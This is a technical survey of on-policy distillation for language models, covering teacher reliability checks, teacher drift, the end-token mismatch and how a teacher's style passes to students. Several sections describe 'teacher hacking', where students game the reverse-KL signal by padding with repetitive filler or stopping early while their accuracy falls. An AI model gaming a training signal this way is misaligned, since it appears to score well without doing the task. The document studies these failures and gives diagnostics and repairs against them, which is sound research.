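| Distillation on every prompt | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Distillation with the gate | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers | 57.6 | 64.9 |

The gate helped in all three fields at both sizes. The clearest case is the 35-billion-parameter student on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Ordinary distillation raised its score only from 60.0 to 60.2, but gated distillation raised it to 64.0, above the teacher's 62.7. However, each teacher was the student's own starting model after GRPO, so the last row of the table shows that training directly on the verifier's marks had already given a slightly higher average than gated distillation.

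Most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring unreliable teachers, and less from what replaces them. For the smaller student in mathematics, skipping the failed prompts raised the average from 62.2 to 63.5, and using GRPO on them instead raised it to 64.7. When one small student trained on all three fields together, skipping scored slightly higher than GRPO (55.0 versus 54.5). An overly strict gate can do harm. In a test with five solutions per prompt, requiring three correct ones worked best, and requiring all five made the student score lower than ungated distillation on one of three competitions.

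The test adds little time because the teacher would otherwise be idle while the student generates text. It added 5.9% to the time per step in the larger code run. In a smaller run, it raised the use of the teacher's processors from 9.8% to 78.9%.

But the gate measures whether the teacher can solve the problem, while informativeness measures whether it can rank the student's solutions. A teacher might pass the gate with three solutions that split 24 into 20 and 4, and still give a low score to a student's correct solution that uses subtraction.

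### Continuing from the student's text

Even a capable teacher can go wrong after a mistake in the student's text, as in the earlier example of 17 × 4 = 58. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by cutting a 1.7-billion-parameter student's solutions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and having a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish them.

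Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the original teacher solved an average of 57.8% of problems from scratch, but only 53.7% when it continued from the student's text. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the teacher's own solutions much more than its continuations, so the gap grew from 4.1 to 7.5 points.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose first training the teacher on unfinished student solutions. They give it a problem and a fixed piece of student text, sample eight continuations, and apply GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer. The teacher can't delete anything, so it has to learn to correct mistakes as it writes. The last column shows the student's accuracy after standard distillation from each teacher, up from 22.5% before training.

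| Teacher | From scratch | From 20% | From 80% | Average of four depths | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 54.2 | 39.4 |
| After training on student text | 60.2 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 41.3 |

Making the teacher almost four points better at solving problems did not improve the student. Training the teacher on student text left it slightly worse at solving problems than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but its student scored about two points higher. The advantage was similar (47.7 versus 45.4) when the teacher could also take over the writing for short stretches. The teacher trained on student text also helped a smaller student whose text it had never seen. The method requires an additional training run for the teacher, which the paper does not count when it compares the resources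 used to train students.

A teacher that has been shown the solution can still repeat a student's error. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that repeatedly wrote, in Korean, that a dodecagon has ten sides. At the first two mentions the paper examines, the most likely token from the teacher, which had been shown the solution, would have corrected the number to twelve. At a later mention, 314 tokens into the response, the teacher predicted the same error as the student.

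They call this teacher drift, and their method tries to cut off each response before it starts. It makes the cut where the teacher's probabilities for the student's text have become nearly as high as the student's own. The teacher then continues from the cut, and the student learns from the shortened text only if the teacher reaches the right answer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over ten languages was 10.0% when training on the whole response, 10.8% with the shortened text and 11.6% with the check added. Training only on shortened text that failed the check gave 10.2%. The differences are small, but they support checking that the teacher can correctly finish the student's shortened text before using its feedback.

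How much an external teacher helps also depends on the position in the response. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained students on one tenth of each rollout at a time. Early and middle segments helped most, and training on late segments could leave the student worse than before. For one pair of models, training on only the first tenth of the maximum length cut training time from 29.7 hours to 5.3 and lowered average accuracy only from 54.8 to 53.3. For a second pair, it raised accuracy from 73.0 to 74.1.

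In these experiments, the KL divergence between student and teacher rose towards the end of the response, whereas Cho and colleagues saw the two models come to agree. Both groups link the pattern they saw to less reliable feedback. Neither agreement nor disagreement alone therefore shows that the teacher's feedback is reliable, so a developer has to let the teacher finish some solutions and check its answers against the correct ones.

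### What a correct final answer can hide

All these checks treat a rollout with the right final answer as good. A student might write 17 × 4 = 58 and then 340 + 58 = 408. The errors cancel, so the verifier gives the rollout full marks. A teacher that detects the errors gives both steps low scores, which lowers its informativeness even though its scores are more accurate than the verifier's.

The problem gets worse when a developer shows the teacher the answer. When every ordinary teacher attempt at a problem fails, *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) gives the teacher the correct answer, asks it for a natural derivation, and keeps the derivation if it reaches that answer. If this also fails, the method uses the teacher attempt closest to what the student would be likely to write, even though that attempt may be wrong.

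*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited solutions of this kind, using GPT-5.4 to check 30 from each of several sources for invalid steps and for reasoning that worked backwards from the answer. "Repaired" solutions are failed attempts that the teacher continued after seeing the answer.

| Solutions | Problematic before filtering | Problematic after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct final answer | 1 of 30 | – |
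| Written with the answer as a hint | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Repaired with the answer as a hint | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The filter removes the 20% of hinted solutions with the most suspicious jumps, meaning surprising steps that come when the answer already looks certain. It is imprecise, since 13 of 30 rejected solutions were acceptable. With samples this small, the difference between 1 and 8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvements from filtering could be due to chance. The audit also relies on a single judge model. Still, ordinary correct solutions look fairly safe in mathematics, while the reasoning in hinted solutions needs a separate check.

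Every check here also needs an answer key or a program that can mark responses, so none transfers directly to open-ended writing. Measuring informativeness requires enough correct and incorrect rollouts as well. Wang and colleagues' base student initially solved 0.4% of its attempts at the 2025 AIME, so 250 attempts would yield about one correct rollout. Easier problems would yield more, but they would show only how the teacher behaves on easier problems.

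### A checklist

1. Set aside problems with known answers that resemble the training problems. Sample at least 16 rollouts for each from the student, and keep the problems with both correct and incorrect ones.
2. Read some of the correct rollouts and remove those with invalid reasoning.
3. Score the rest with the teacher. Compute informativeness within each problem, its standard error, and the share of pairs in which the correct rollout scores higher. Read the wrong rollouts that outscore right ones.
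4. For a privileged teacher, repeat step 3 with an incorrect solution and with a solution to an unrelated problem. If the results barely change, the solution isn't what drives the feedback.
5. Have the teacher solve each training problem three times. Where it fails at least twice, leave its feedback out.
6. Have the teacher finish student solutions cut at several depths. Use its feedback only up to the depth at which it still usually succeeds, or train it on such text first.
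7. Run a short trial with the teacher and another with the verifier alone, and compare their accuracy on hard problems as well as easy ones, since fast early gains can level off. Run the trial even if informativeness is slightly negative at the start, because it may recover.
8. Repeat step 3 with fresh rollouts at regular checkpoints, and reduce the teacher coefficient if informativeness stays below zero.

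## When the student satisfies the teacher and gets worse

Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, in the sense that a low reverse KL means the student behaves well "from the teacher model's point of view". The reasoning is sound. A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything it was trained on, so a student can move towards worthless text that scores highly. A student that minimised reverse KL perfectly would instead be an exact copy of the teacher, with the same accuracy.

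*What Broke & Why* (2026) narrows the claim to "non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, not unhackable". Training can still fail if the teacher is wrong or has been damaged by compression, or if it scores text that came from a tool instead of the student.

Training can also fail with a good teacher, because the argument applies to the KL of complete responses, and developers usually optimise a different objective. Thinking Machines train each token only on its own log-ratio, and report that including the log-ratios of later tokens did not improve their results. Developers also tend to monitor a per-token average, which can look acceptable even when the complete responses are very unlike the teacher's.

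Evidence of this appeared two years before the Thinking Machines article. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained small students on reverse KL and found that the students sometimes wrote degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They then drew each training token from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher, so that the teacher could steer the text away from such phrases.

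### Teacher hacking on a fixed dataset

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) defined one form of this problem, which they called teacher hacking, in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. In teacher hacking, the student moves closer to the teacher during training but further from the true distribution, which the teacher only approximates. The simplest case is a student that starts closer to the true distribution than its teacher does. Li and colleagues' student, which lost the gains from its earlier reinforcement learning, is probably an example.

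The true distribution is normally unknown, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter T5 model as an "oracle" and treated its responses to real prompts as the truth. For a news summarisation task, they fine-tuned an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on 25,000 of the oracle's responses. They then distilled the teacher into the student on 200,000 prompts and measured the student's distance to the teacher and to the oracle on held-out prompts.

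In the first experiment, the student made 50 passes over one fixed set of teacher responses. Its distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. Plotted against each other, the two distances form a U-shaped curve, much like the one Gao and colleagues found for reward models. The same thing happened when the student trained on reverse KL instead of forward KL.

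Teacher hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a student fits its training examples but moves further from the teacher on new prompts. A developer who measures the distance to the teacher on held-out prompts will notice overfitting but miss teacher hacking, during which that distance looks fine. Tiapkin and colleagues saw both problems. When they distilled the 800-million-parameter teacher into a 77-million-parameter student, the held-out distance rose slightly, which they attribute to overfitting.

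Teacher hacking did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every batch. When the student wrote only 10% of the batches, its distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared. For developers who can't generate fresh responses, the experiments suggest stopping after one to three passes over the data, using more varied prompts, or collecting several teacher responses to each prompt. More varied prompts helped in summarisation and instruction following but made almost no difference in translation.

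The experiments also suggest a warning sign that developers can check without an oracle. With fresh responses, the distance to the teacher followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With fixed data, it departed from that line when teacher hacking began. For example, if the distance is 8 after one pass and 4 after four passes, the power law predicts 2 after sixteen, because the distance halves each time training quadruples. If it is 3 instead, the developer should check the student against correct answers. This sign is untested on long reasoning, and a change in the learning rate could also bend the curve.

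### A collapse on fresh samples

Cui and colleagues describe a failure in a training run where the student wrote every response afresh. The student was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and the teacher was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training took 100 rounds of 256 responses, each limited to 8,192 tokens. The table shows how the models behaved on AIME problems.

| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
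|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 1,180 | 8,160 | 3,090 |
| Responses that hit the limit | 4.1% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Responses with severe repetition | 4.2% | 38.0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose a little, but nearly every response was cut off at the length limit. This wasn't visible in the training loss, which converged as smoothly as it did in a successful run with a different pair of models. In that run, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition.

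The figures in the table show how this fits with the "unhackable" argument. The KL divergence between two models' complete responses is at least as large as the KL divergence for any yes-or-no property of those responses. For hitting the limit, that is

0.994 · log(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 · log(0.006/0.979) = 3.8

So the student had not reached a low reverse KL on complete responses. At 3.8, it was more than seven times the 0.51 from the earlier choice between 68 and 58. But spread over 8,160 tokens, it comes to less than 0.0005 per token, which is too small to notice on a training curve.

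Cui and colleagues found that the teacher's scores in the failing pair were misleading before training began. They ranked the initial student's responses by average log-ratio. In the successful pair, the highest-scoring responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In the failing pair, almost none of the top tenth were correct, and many were long and repetitive. One was almost entirely "T 10" repeated more than two thousand times.

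Repetitive text scores well because it is predictable. After a few repetitions, both models give the next one a probability close to 1, so the log-ratio is close to zero. Suppose a nonsense response begins with 20 tokens that each have a log-ratio of −5, then repeats itself for 8,000 tokens with a log-ratio of zero. Its average is −0.012. A sensible solution might average −0.2 because the models' probabilities differ slightly on many wording choices, so the nonsense gets the better score.

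The teacher also usually fails to break a loop that the student has started. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) cut off repetitive student responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had an 8-billion-parameter teacher continue them. When the teacher always chose its most likely token, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. A teacher that almost never starts repeating itself can still give high probability to repetition that another model has started.

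Tiapkin and colleagues found fresh samples safe, yet this collapse happened on fresh samples. Both results can be right, because fresh samples only fix a lack of variety in the data. They don't help if the teacher inaccurately scores the kind of text the student writes, and they can even make things worse, since a student that repeats itself more often gives the teacher more repetition to score. The T5 student was also better protected, because it had learned from the same oracle as its teacher before distillation and because summaries leave little room for long loops. Cui and colleagues started from a base model without such preparation and let it generate thousands of tokens.

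They tested two repairs that need no verifier. The first excludes from the loss every response that reaches the length limit. The second starts from a student already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions, where the base student scored 1.4% before distillation.

| Teacher | No repair | Truncated responses left out | Fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|---|
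| 4B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| 8B | 10.4 | 10.9 | – |
| 30B | 10.5 | 13.1 | – |

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the first repair brought the student back from the early stages of collapse, although only about 10% of its responses still counted towards the loss. The fine-tuned student never collapsed, but it also started with higher accuracy, so avoiding collapse does not fully explain its lead.

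Leaving out truncated responses discards correct solutions that need more space, which probably affects hard problems most. It also misses loops that end by themselves, like one initial response that repeated a meaningless string for 6,465 tokens and then stopped.

Similar problems occur in larger models. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student got worse at its tasks during distillation while its responses grew rapidly and often hit the length limit. The paper proposes excluding special tokens, such as the markers that structure a conversation, from the loss and adding a penalty for moving away from the starting student. Cui and colleagues already used such a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so a weak one is not enough.

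### Padding and stopping early

Wang and colleagues describe two ways a student's average log-ratio can improve while its reasoning does not. Both depend on response length.

The first is padding. Suppose a wrong solution has T₀ tokens whose log-ratios add up to A, and the student then adds filler with an average log-ratio of f until the response has T tokens. The new average is

A/T + f · (T − T₀)/T

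If the solution has 500 tokens and A is −100, the average is −0.20 per token. Adding 1,500 tokens of filler at −0.01 each brings the total to −115 and the average to −0.0575. The answer is still wrong, but the average penalty is 71% smaller. More filler moves the average closer to f, so padding helps whenever f is higher than the solution's own average. Repetition works well as filler because its log-ratio is almost zero.

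The second is stopping early, which improves the average whenever the beginning of a response has a higher average than the whole. Suppose a 600-token solution has log-ratios that add up to −90, for an average of −0.15. Its first 20 tokens restate the problem in words to which the teacher assigns high probability, and their log-ratios add up to +0.4. If the student stops there, the average rises to +0.02, but the response contains no answer.

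This calculation leaves out the token that ends the response. If the teacher assigns a very low probability to ending there, that token might have a log-ratio of −10. The average over 21 tokens is then −0.46, and stopping early no longer raises the score. So the exploit works only if the teacher assigns the early ending a high enough probability, or if the training setup doesn't score the end token properly.

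Summing the log-ratios instead of averaging them would remove the benefit of padding, since −115 is worse than −100, but it would also favor short responses. Gu and colleagues originally gave each token the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, and found that this led students to write empty responses. They then divided the sum over later tokens by the number of those tokens, which reduces the bias towards short responses but lets later filler dilute a penalty.

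Wang and colleagues' claim that the student discovers these shortcuts is only loosely true when each token is trained on its own log-ratio, because filler tokens then get no credit for diluting the penalties on other tokens. Padding can still weaken the correction of mistakes if the loss is averaged over each response, as in Cui and colleagues' runs. A mistake with a log-ratio of −1.61 contributes −1.61/500 in the short solution and −1.61/2,000 in the padded one, so it gets a quarter of the correction.

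Both patterns appeared in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's responses became much longer and its accuracy fell, while the average log-ratio kept improving. In another, the student ended up writing extremely short responses that also scored well with the teacher.

Their repairs limit the influence of extreme log-ratios. Clipping replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint. Compression replaces a log-ratio x with sign(x) · log(1 + |x|), which leaves small values almost unchanged and shrinks large ones while preserving their order. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier examples and one extreme value, with an illustrative clipping range of −2 to 2.

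| Token | Log-ratio | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 instead of 68 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.96 |
| "So" instead of "Therefore" | −2.89 | −2.00 | −1.36 |
| Extreme disagreement | −22.5 | −2.00 | −3.16 |

Both methods shrink the large penalties that padding would dilute, so the student gains less from padding. But the word "So" still gets a larger penalty than the number 58.

With the smaller of Wang and colleagues' two GRPO-trained teachers, clipping raised the base student's average by 0.5 points and compression raised it by 2.3. With the larger teacher, clipping raised it by 1.4 points and compression by 0.1. They conclude that clipping is better when student and teacher are far apart, because compression preserves more of the noise in extreme values. This is a reasonable guess but not an established rule, since it rests on only two teachers and differences of one or two points.

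Another option is to control response length directly. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) starts training with a low length limit and raises it only while the student's predictions remain varied enough, as measured by entropy. Compared with a fixed limit of 4,096 tokens, this improved average accuracy by 3.6 points and made responses about a third as long.

### An end token the student never writes

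Some runaway responses have a much simpler cause, which is a mismatch in the special token that models write to end a response. A base model may use a different token from a model trained for conversation. The Qwen3 base models use one that marks the end of a text, while the post-trained models usually use one that marks the end of a chat turn. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) and *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both traced length problems to this mismatch.

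Suppose the student has finished its solution and wants to stop. The probabilities might be

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| End of text | 0.8 | 0.00001 |
| End of turn | almost 0 | 0.999 |
| New line | 0.2 | 0.00099 |

Both models favour stopping, but with different end-of-text tokens. When the student writes its own token, the log-ratio is log(0.00001/0.8) = −11.3, so training makes that token less likely. The teacher's token would get a large positive log-ratio, but the student never writes it. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured its probability under the student at about 10⁻¹¹.

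The student can therefore lower its reverse KL only by shifting probability between the other two tokens. The reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher's relative probabilities for them, which favour a new line 99 to 1. Training therefore cuts the student's rate of stopping from 80% to 1%, although the teacher would almost always have stopped. In the actual Qwen3 run, the student's probability for its own end token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero.

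Zhang, Liao and colleagues confirmed the cause with two controls. In one, they treated the two end tokens as the same when computing the log-ratio. In the other, they kept the mismatch but left the end token out of the loss. The student was again the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, this time with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| | Original | End tokens aligned | End token left out |
|---|---|---|---|
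| Training responses that hit the limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Average length in validation, tokens | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
| Teacher's probability on shared top-16 tokens | 0.988 | 0.989 | about 0.99 |

The last row shows that the overlap measure Li and colleagues recommend can miss a collapse. Overlap is practically the same in the collapsed run as in the repaired ones, because the student and teacher predict similar continuations of a loop. Zhang, Liao and colleagues call this "spurious agreement".

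A mismatch on an ordinary token is much less harmful than one on the token that ends a response, because the student can avoid the ordinary token but still has to end its response. When the teacher was made to strongly reject one common token at a time, including "So" and "The", the student stopped using that token and accuracy fell only slightly.

Yang, Yu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding up the probabilities of all end tokens and treating them as a single decision to stop. In the example, this changes the log-ratio for stopping from −11.3 to log(0.99901/0.8) = +0.22, so training encourages the student to stop. Two variants that moved the teacher's stopping probability onto the student's own end token worked about as well. When they instead made the software stop at either token, responses grew almost exactly as before, because that doesn't change the penalty on the student's own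 token.

Adding up the probabilities also helped with Llama and Gemma models. Comparing configuration files is not enough to catch the mismatch in Gemma, because both models are set to accept the same two end tokens, but the student mostly uses one and the teacher the other.

Yang, Yu and colleagues used the same student and teacher models as Cui and colleagues, so the mismatch probably contributed to the collapse on fresh samples too, although Cui and colleagues did not test for it. It would also help explain why fine-tuning worked, since a student fine-tuned on chat-formatted solutions learns the end token. But it doesn't explain why the teacher preferred repetitive responses from the start, because a single log-ratio of −11 lowers the average of a 1,000-token response by only 0.011.

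Runaway length can also have causes other than the mismatch. In a run that started from an early checkpoint of another model, K2-Horizon, the student learned the teacher's end token, but late in training its responses grew longer again and its probability of stopping collapsed.

Comparing more of the vocabulary does not solve the problem if the objective is still reverse KL, which, unlike forward KL, hardly affects tokens that the student rarely picks. Zhang, Liao and colleagues computed reverse KL over 16 tokens at each position instead of just the sampled one, and the share of responses that hit the limit still rose from 14% to 100%.

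They therefore switch to forward KL at positions where the student gives too little probability to tokens with high probability under the teacher. Starting from base models, this raised average accuracy on four competitions from 15.8 to 18.1 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, 25.0 to 27.5 for a 4-billion-parameter student, and 28.4 to 30.1 for an 8-billion-parameter student. Each training step took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Using forward KL everywhere did no better. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* instead mixes the two directions at every position, and finds that a high weight on forward KL prevents runaway length with little or no loss of accuracy.

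Forward KL can still miss the end token if the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens and the end token isn't among them. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) always adds the end tokens to the tokens it keeps.

### What to log during training

The training loss and the average log-ratio can both look healthy in a failing run. The measurements below can reveal the failure, and only the accuracy check needs known answers.

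| What to log | Warning pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the teacher on held-out prompts | Rises while the training loss falls | Ordinary overfitting | Stop earlier or add data |
| The same distance, on logarithmic axes | Leaves its straight line during repeated passes over fixed data | Possible teacher hacking | Mix in fresh responses |
| Accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers | Falls while the average log-ratio improves | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and read its responses |
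| Average log-ratio of the starting student's responses, grouped by length | The longest responses score best | High risk of collapse | Fine-tune the student first |
| Share of responses that hit the limit or repeat themselves | Both rise | Loops | Leave truncated responses out of the loss and check the end tokens |
| Average and total log-ratio per response | The average improves while the total gets worse | Padding | Clip or compress log-ratios, or start with a shorter limit |
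| Response length | Drops sharply while the average log-ratio improves | Early stopping | Check that the loss scores the end token correctly |
| Each model's probability for every end token where responses end | The models favour different tokens, and the student's own falls | End-token mismatch | Add up the probabilities of all end tokens |
| Overlap between the models' most likely tokens | Stays high while responses get longer | Agreement inside loops | Judge the run by length and repetition instead |

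## How a teacher's reasoning style passes to the student

A student can finish training with better accuracy, normal response lengths and its teacher's writing style. The formula for the optimal student predicts this, because the optimal student keeps the teacher's relative preferences among correct answers. Whether this matters depends on three claims that people often conflate: that students adopt the teacher's style, that most of the training signal concerns style, and that this does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a student could copy all its teacher's connectives without any harm.

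### Students that imitate a teacher's text

The clearest before-and-after measurement comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the products of chemical reactions. The student learned to reproduce 40,000 reasoning traces written by its teacher, Kimi K3. They then counted phrases from a fixed list, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", that usually mark backtracking.

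| Source of the traces | Traces with a backtracking phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Teacher | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after imitation | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after two more stages on its own answers | 14.6% | 0.33 |

The percentages slightly overstate the change, because the untrained model's responses were longer, at about 3,900 tokens each, and had more room for such phrases. But the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by 98%. The rate barely recovered in the two later stages, which favoured the student's correct answers over its wrong ones and did not specifically encourage a different writing style.

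The traces may not show how Kimi K3 normally reasons, because it had access to the correct product while writing them and the prompt asked for a concise trace under fixed headings. Aneesh and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two conditions, but either way the student's style came partly from how the developers collected the data.

Students also pick up their teacher's grammatical patterns. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained each GPT-2 student on text from one of five larger models, then tried to identify the student's teacher. They replaced words with their parts of speech, took the 50 most common four-word patterns, and fitted a simple classifier to them. Their results table shows that it identified the teacher 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, where guessing would give 20%. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for some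 datasets, but they are still well above chance.

The probability that each candidate teacher assigned to a student's text did not reliably identify the student's teacher. Gemma, for example, assigned a much lower probability to its own student's summaries than one would expect. A student can therefore have its teacher's sentence patterns even when that teacher assigns its text a low probability, which makes the log-ratio a poor measure of inherited style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) finds the same kind of inheritance in students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so it is not limited to GPT-2, which is a weak and old model. The patterns remained after the researchers removed format markers that a student might have copied.

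In coding agents, the habits are sequences of actions. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared a 32-billion-parameter student with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most distinctive habit of both was to run a test immediately after creating a file. Their action patterns diverged by 0.25, compared with 0.52 between different generations of the same model family. The comparison covers only one teacher-student pair, and both models worked inside the same agent software.

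Students can copy quite superficial features of a teacher's reasoning. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.34 for six students trained on its traces. The models those students started from averaged 0.53. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall but did not learn which problems need more thought.

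Hu and colleagues also report that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their starting models, and describe this as a fixed multiplier that doesn't depend on how hard a problem is. But the figure compares overall averages for each model, so it can't show whether token use grew by the same factor on easy and hard problems. The drop in correlation is better evidence for their point.

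### What happens under a teacher penalty

The chemistry, GPT-2, coding and reaction-time studies all trained students to imitate text written by a teacher. None of them tested a student that writes its own rollouts and learns from a teacher's probabilities, and such a student might behave differently.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tests most directly whether a teacher's style passes to the student, using a trait that is easy to spot. A 3-billion-parameter teacher received a correct solution to each science question and an instruction to write only in Spanish. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student in four ways and checked which language it used afterwards.

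| Who wrote the training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Spanish | Spanish |
| Student | Spanish | Mostly English |

Only the usual form of on-policy distillation, with reverse KL on the student's own text, largely avoided the transfer. According to the paper, this is because the student starts its answers in English, and the teacher then gives an English continuation a reasonable probability despite its instruction. Reverse KL also has very little effect on tokens the student almost never picks, such as a Spanish opening.

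This protection depends on how the student writes before training. A student that matched this teacher perfectly would write in Spanish, so longer training or a few accidental Spanish rollouts might change the result. The protection also shouldn't stop the teacher from changing habits that already vary in the student's writing. If a student writes "So" half the time and "Therefore" the other half, it samples both words often, and reverse KL can easily shift the balance.

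*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found a habit that did transfer when students trained on their own rollouts. Qwen3 models can answer directly or go through a long "thinking" stage first. When students were trained with a privileged teacher that had thinking switched on, then tested with it switched off, up to 69.9% of their responses contained a stray marker from the thinking format, and responses were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as the original model's. The marker appeared in at most 6.7% of responses when the teacher had thinking switched off, and never in responses from the original model or students trained with GRPO.

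The two results are compatible because Qwen3 students can already think, whereas the other student had little tendency to answer English questions in Spanish. Self-distillation also often uses forward KL, which transferred the Spanish too. Ordinary on-policy distillation provides milder evidence, since Yang and colleagues' student ended up with about the same response length as its teacher. Writing its own rollouts therefore gives a student some protection against habits that are foreign to it, but probably much less against habits it shares with the teacher.

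### Where the training signal falls

Fang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, showed an external teacher's feedback to be about 3.5 times as strong per token on stylistic tokens as on mathematical ones. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, did a similar analysis for a privileged teacher. They sorted each token by the first rule that applied:

1. Blank space is style.
2. Digits, operators, mathematical symbols and listed words such as "prime" and "sqrt" are task content.
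3. Punctuation and line breaks are style.
4. Listed discourse and function words, including "therefore", "wait", "no" and "the", are style.
5. Everything else is neutral and stays out of the comparison.

The average size of the log-ratio was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, and the averages for individual rollouts hardly overlapped. This is because a model that has just read a correct solution has no need to write "Wait, let me check", as the chatty solution to 17 × 24 does, so it gives "Wait" a low probability even when the student's solution is correct.

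The cautions about Fang and colleagues' ratio also apply here. For instance, these rules count "no" as style, even though it began the correction of 58 to 68 in the GRPO example.

Fang and colleagues also compared the student's predictions with those of its own pretrained base model, without a teacher. The ratio of style to mathematics was 4.1, higher than with the teacher. This is probably because several connectives fit in most places, while the preceding text usually leaves only one sensible digit, so any two versions of a model would disagree more about connectives than about digits. A ratio of three or four is therefore not a sign of an unusually bad teacher, though the student still receives all that feedback on its wording.

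In the RLCSD experiments, four earlier self-distillation methods all made responses shorter during mathematics training, the opposite of the runaway length described in the previous section. Two of them also became unstable. Accuracy either got worse or stopped improving. These results would be expected from a teacher that keeps discouraging hesitation and checking, but they don't show that the wording caused the accuracy problems.

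### Subtracting what a wrong solution does

RLCSD tries to remove the stylistic part of the signal by giving the teacher a wrong solution as well. Both solutions appear in the same prompt, and both carry the label of a correct reference. If reading any solution makes the teacher more direct, the effect on "Wait" should be about the same in both cases and cancel out. For a token y that the student sampled, the signal is

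e = log π_T(y | correct solution) − log( average of π_T(y | wrong solution) )

The average runs over four of the student's own wrong rollouts on the same problem, never including the rollout under evaluation.

Suppose the student writes 58 with probability 0.5 and "Wait" with probability 0.3. After a correct solution, the teacher gives 58 a probability of 0.02 and "Wait" 0.05. One of the four wrong solutions contains the same slip, and after it the teacher gives 58 a probability of 0.8. After each of the other three, it gives 58 a probability of 0.02, so the average over the four is 0.215. The teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.06 after each of the four wrong solutions.

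| Token | Log-ratio with the correct solution only | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | −3.22 | −2.37 |
| "Wait" | −1.79 | −0.18 |

The signal stays large for the error but nearly disappears for the hesitation. One wrong solution isn't enough, because if it contained a different mistake, 58 would have a probability of 0.02 in both cases and the signal would be zero. When Pan, Tao and colleagues chose the least similar wrong solution, the average signal had the wrong sign for 51% of incorrect rollouts. Averaging over several wrong solutions reduced this to less than 8%.

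The method compresses this signal to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds it to the GRPO advantage, without changing the advantage's sign, rather than training on the signal directly. In the rollout where the student wrote 58 and then corrected itself, the advantage for 58 falls from +0.58 to +0.10. In the rollout that ended wrong, it falls from −1.73 to −2.21. The method skips groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, so, like RLAD, it provides no training signal on problems the student never solves.

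The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and on four sets of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. "Earlier" is the best of the four older self-distillation methods in each case.

| Model | Maths: GRPO | Earlier | RLCSD | Logic: GRPO | Earlier | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.1 | 52.6 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.0 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
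| Qwen3 8B | 78.6 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

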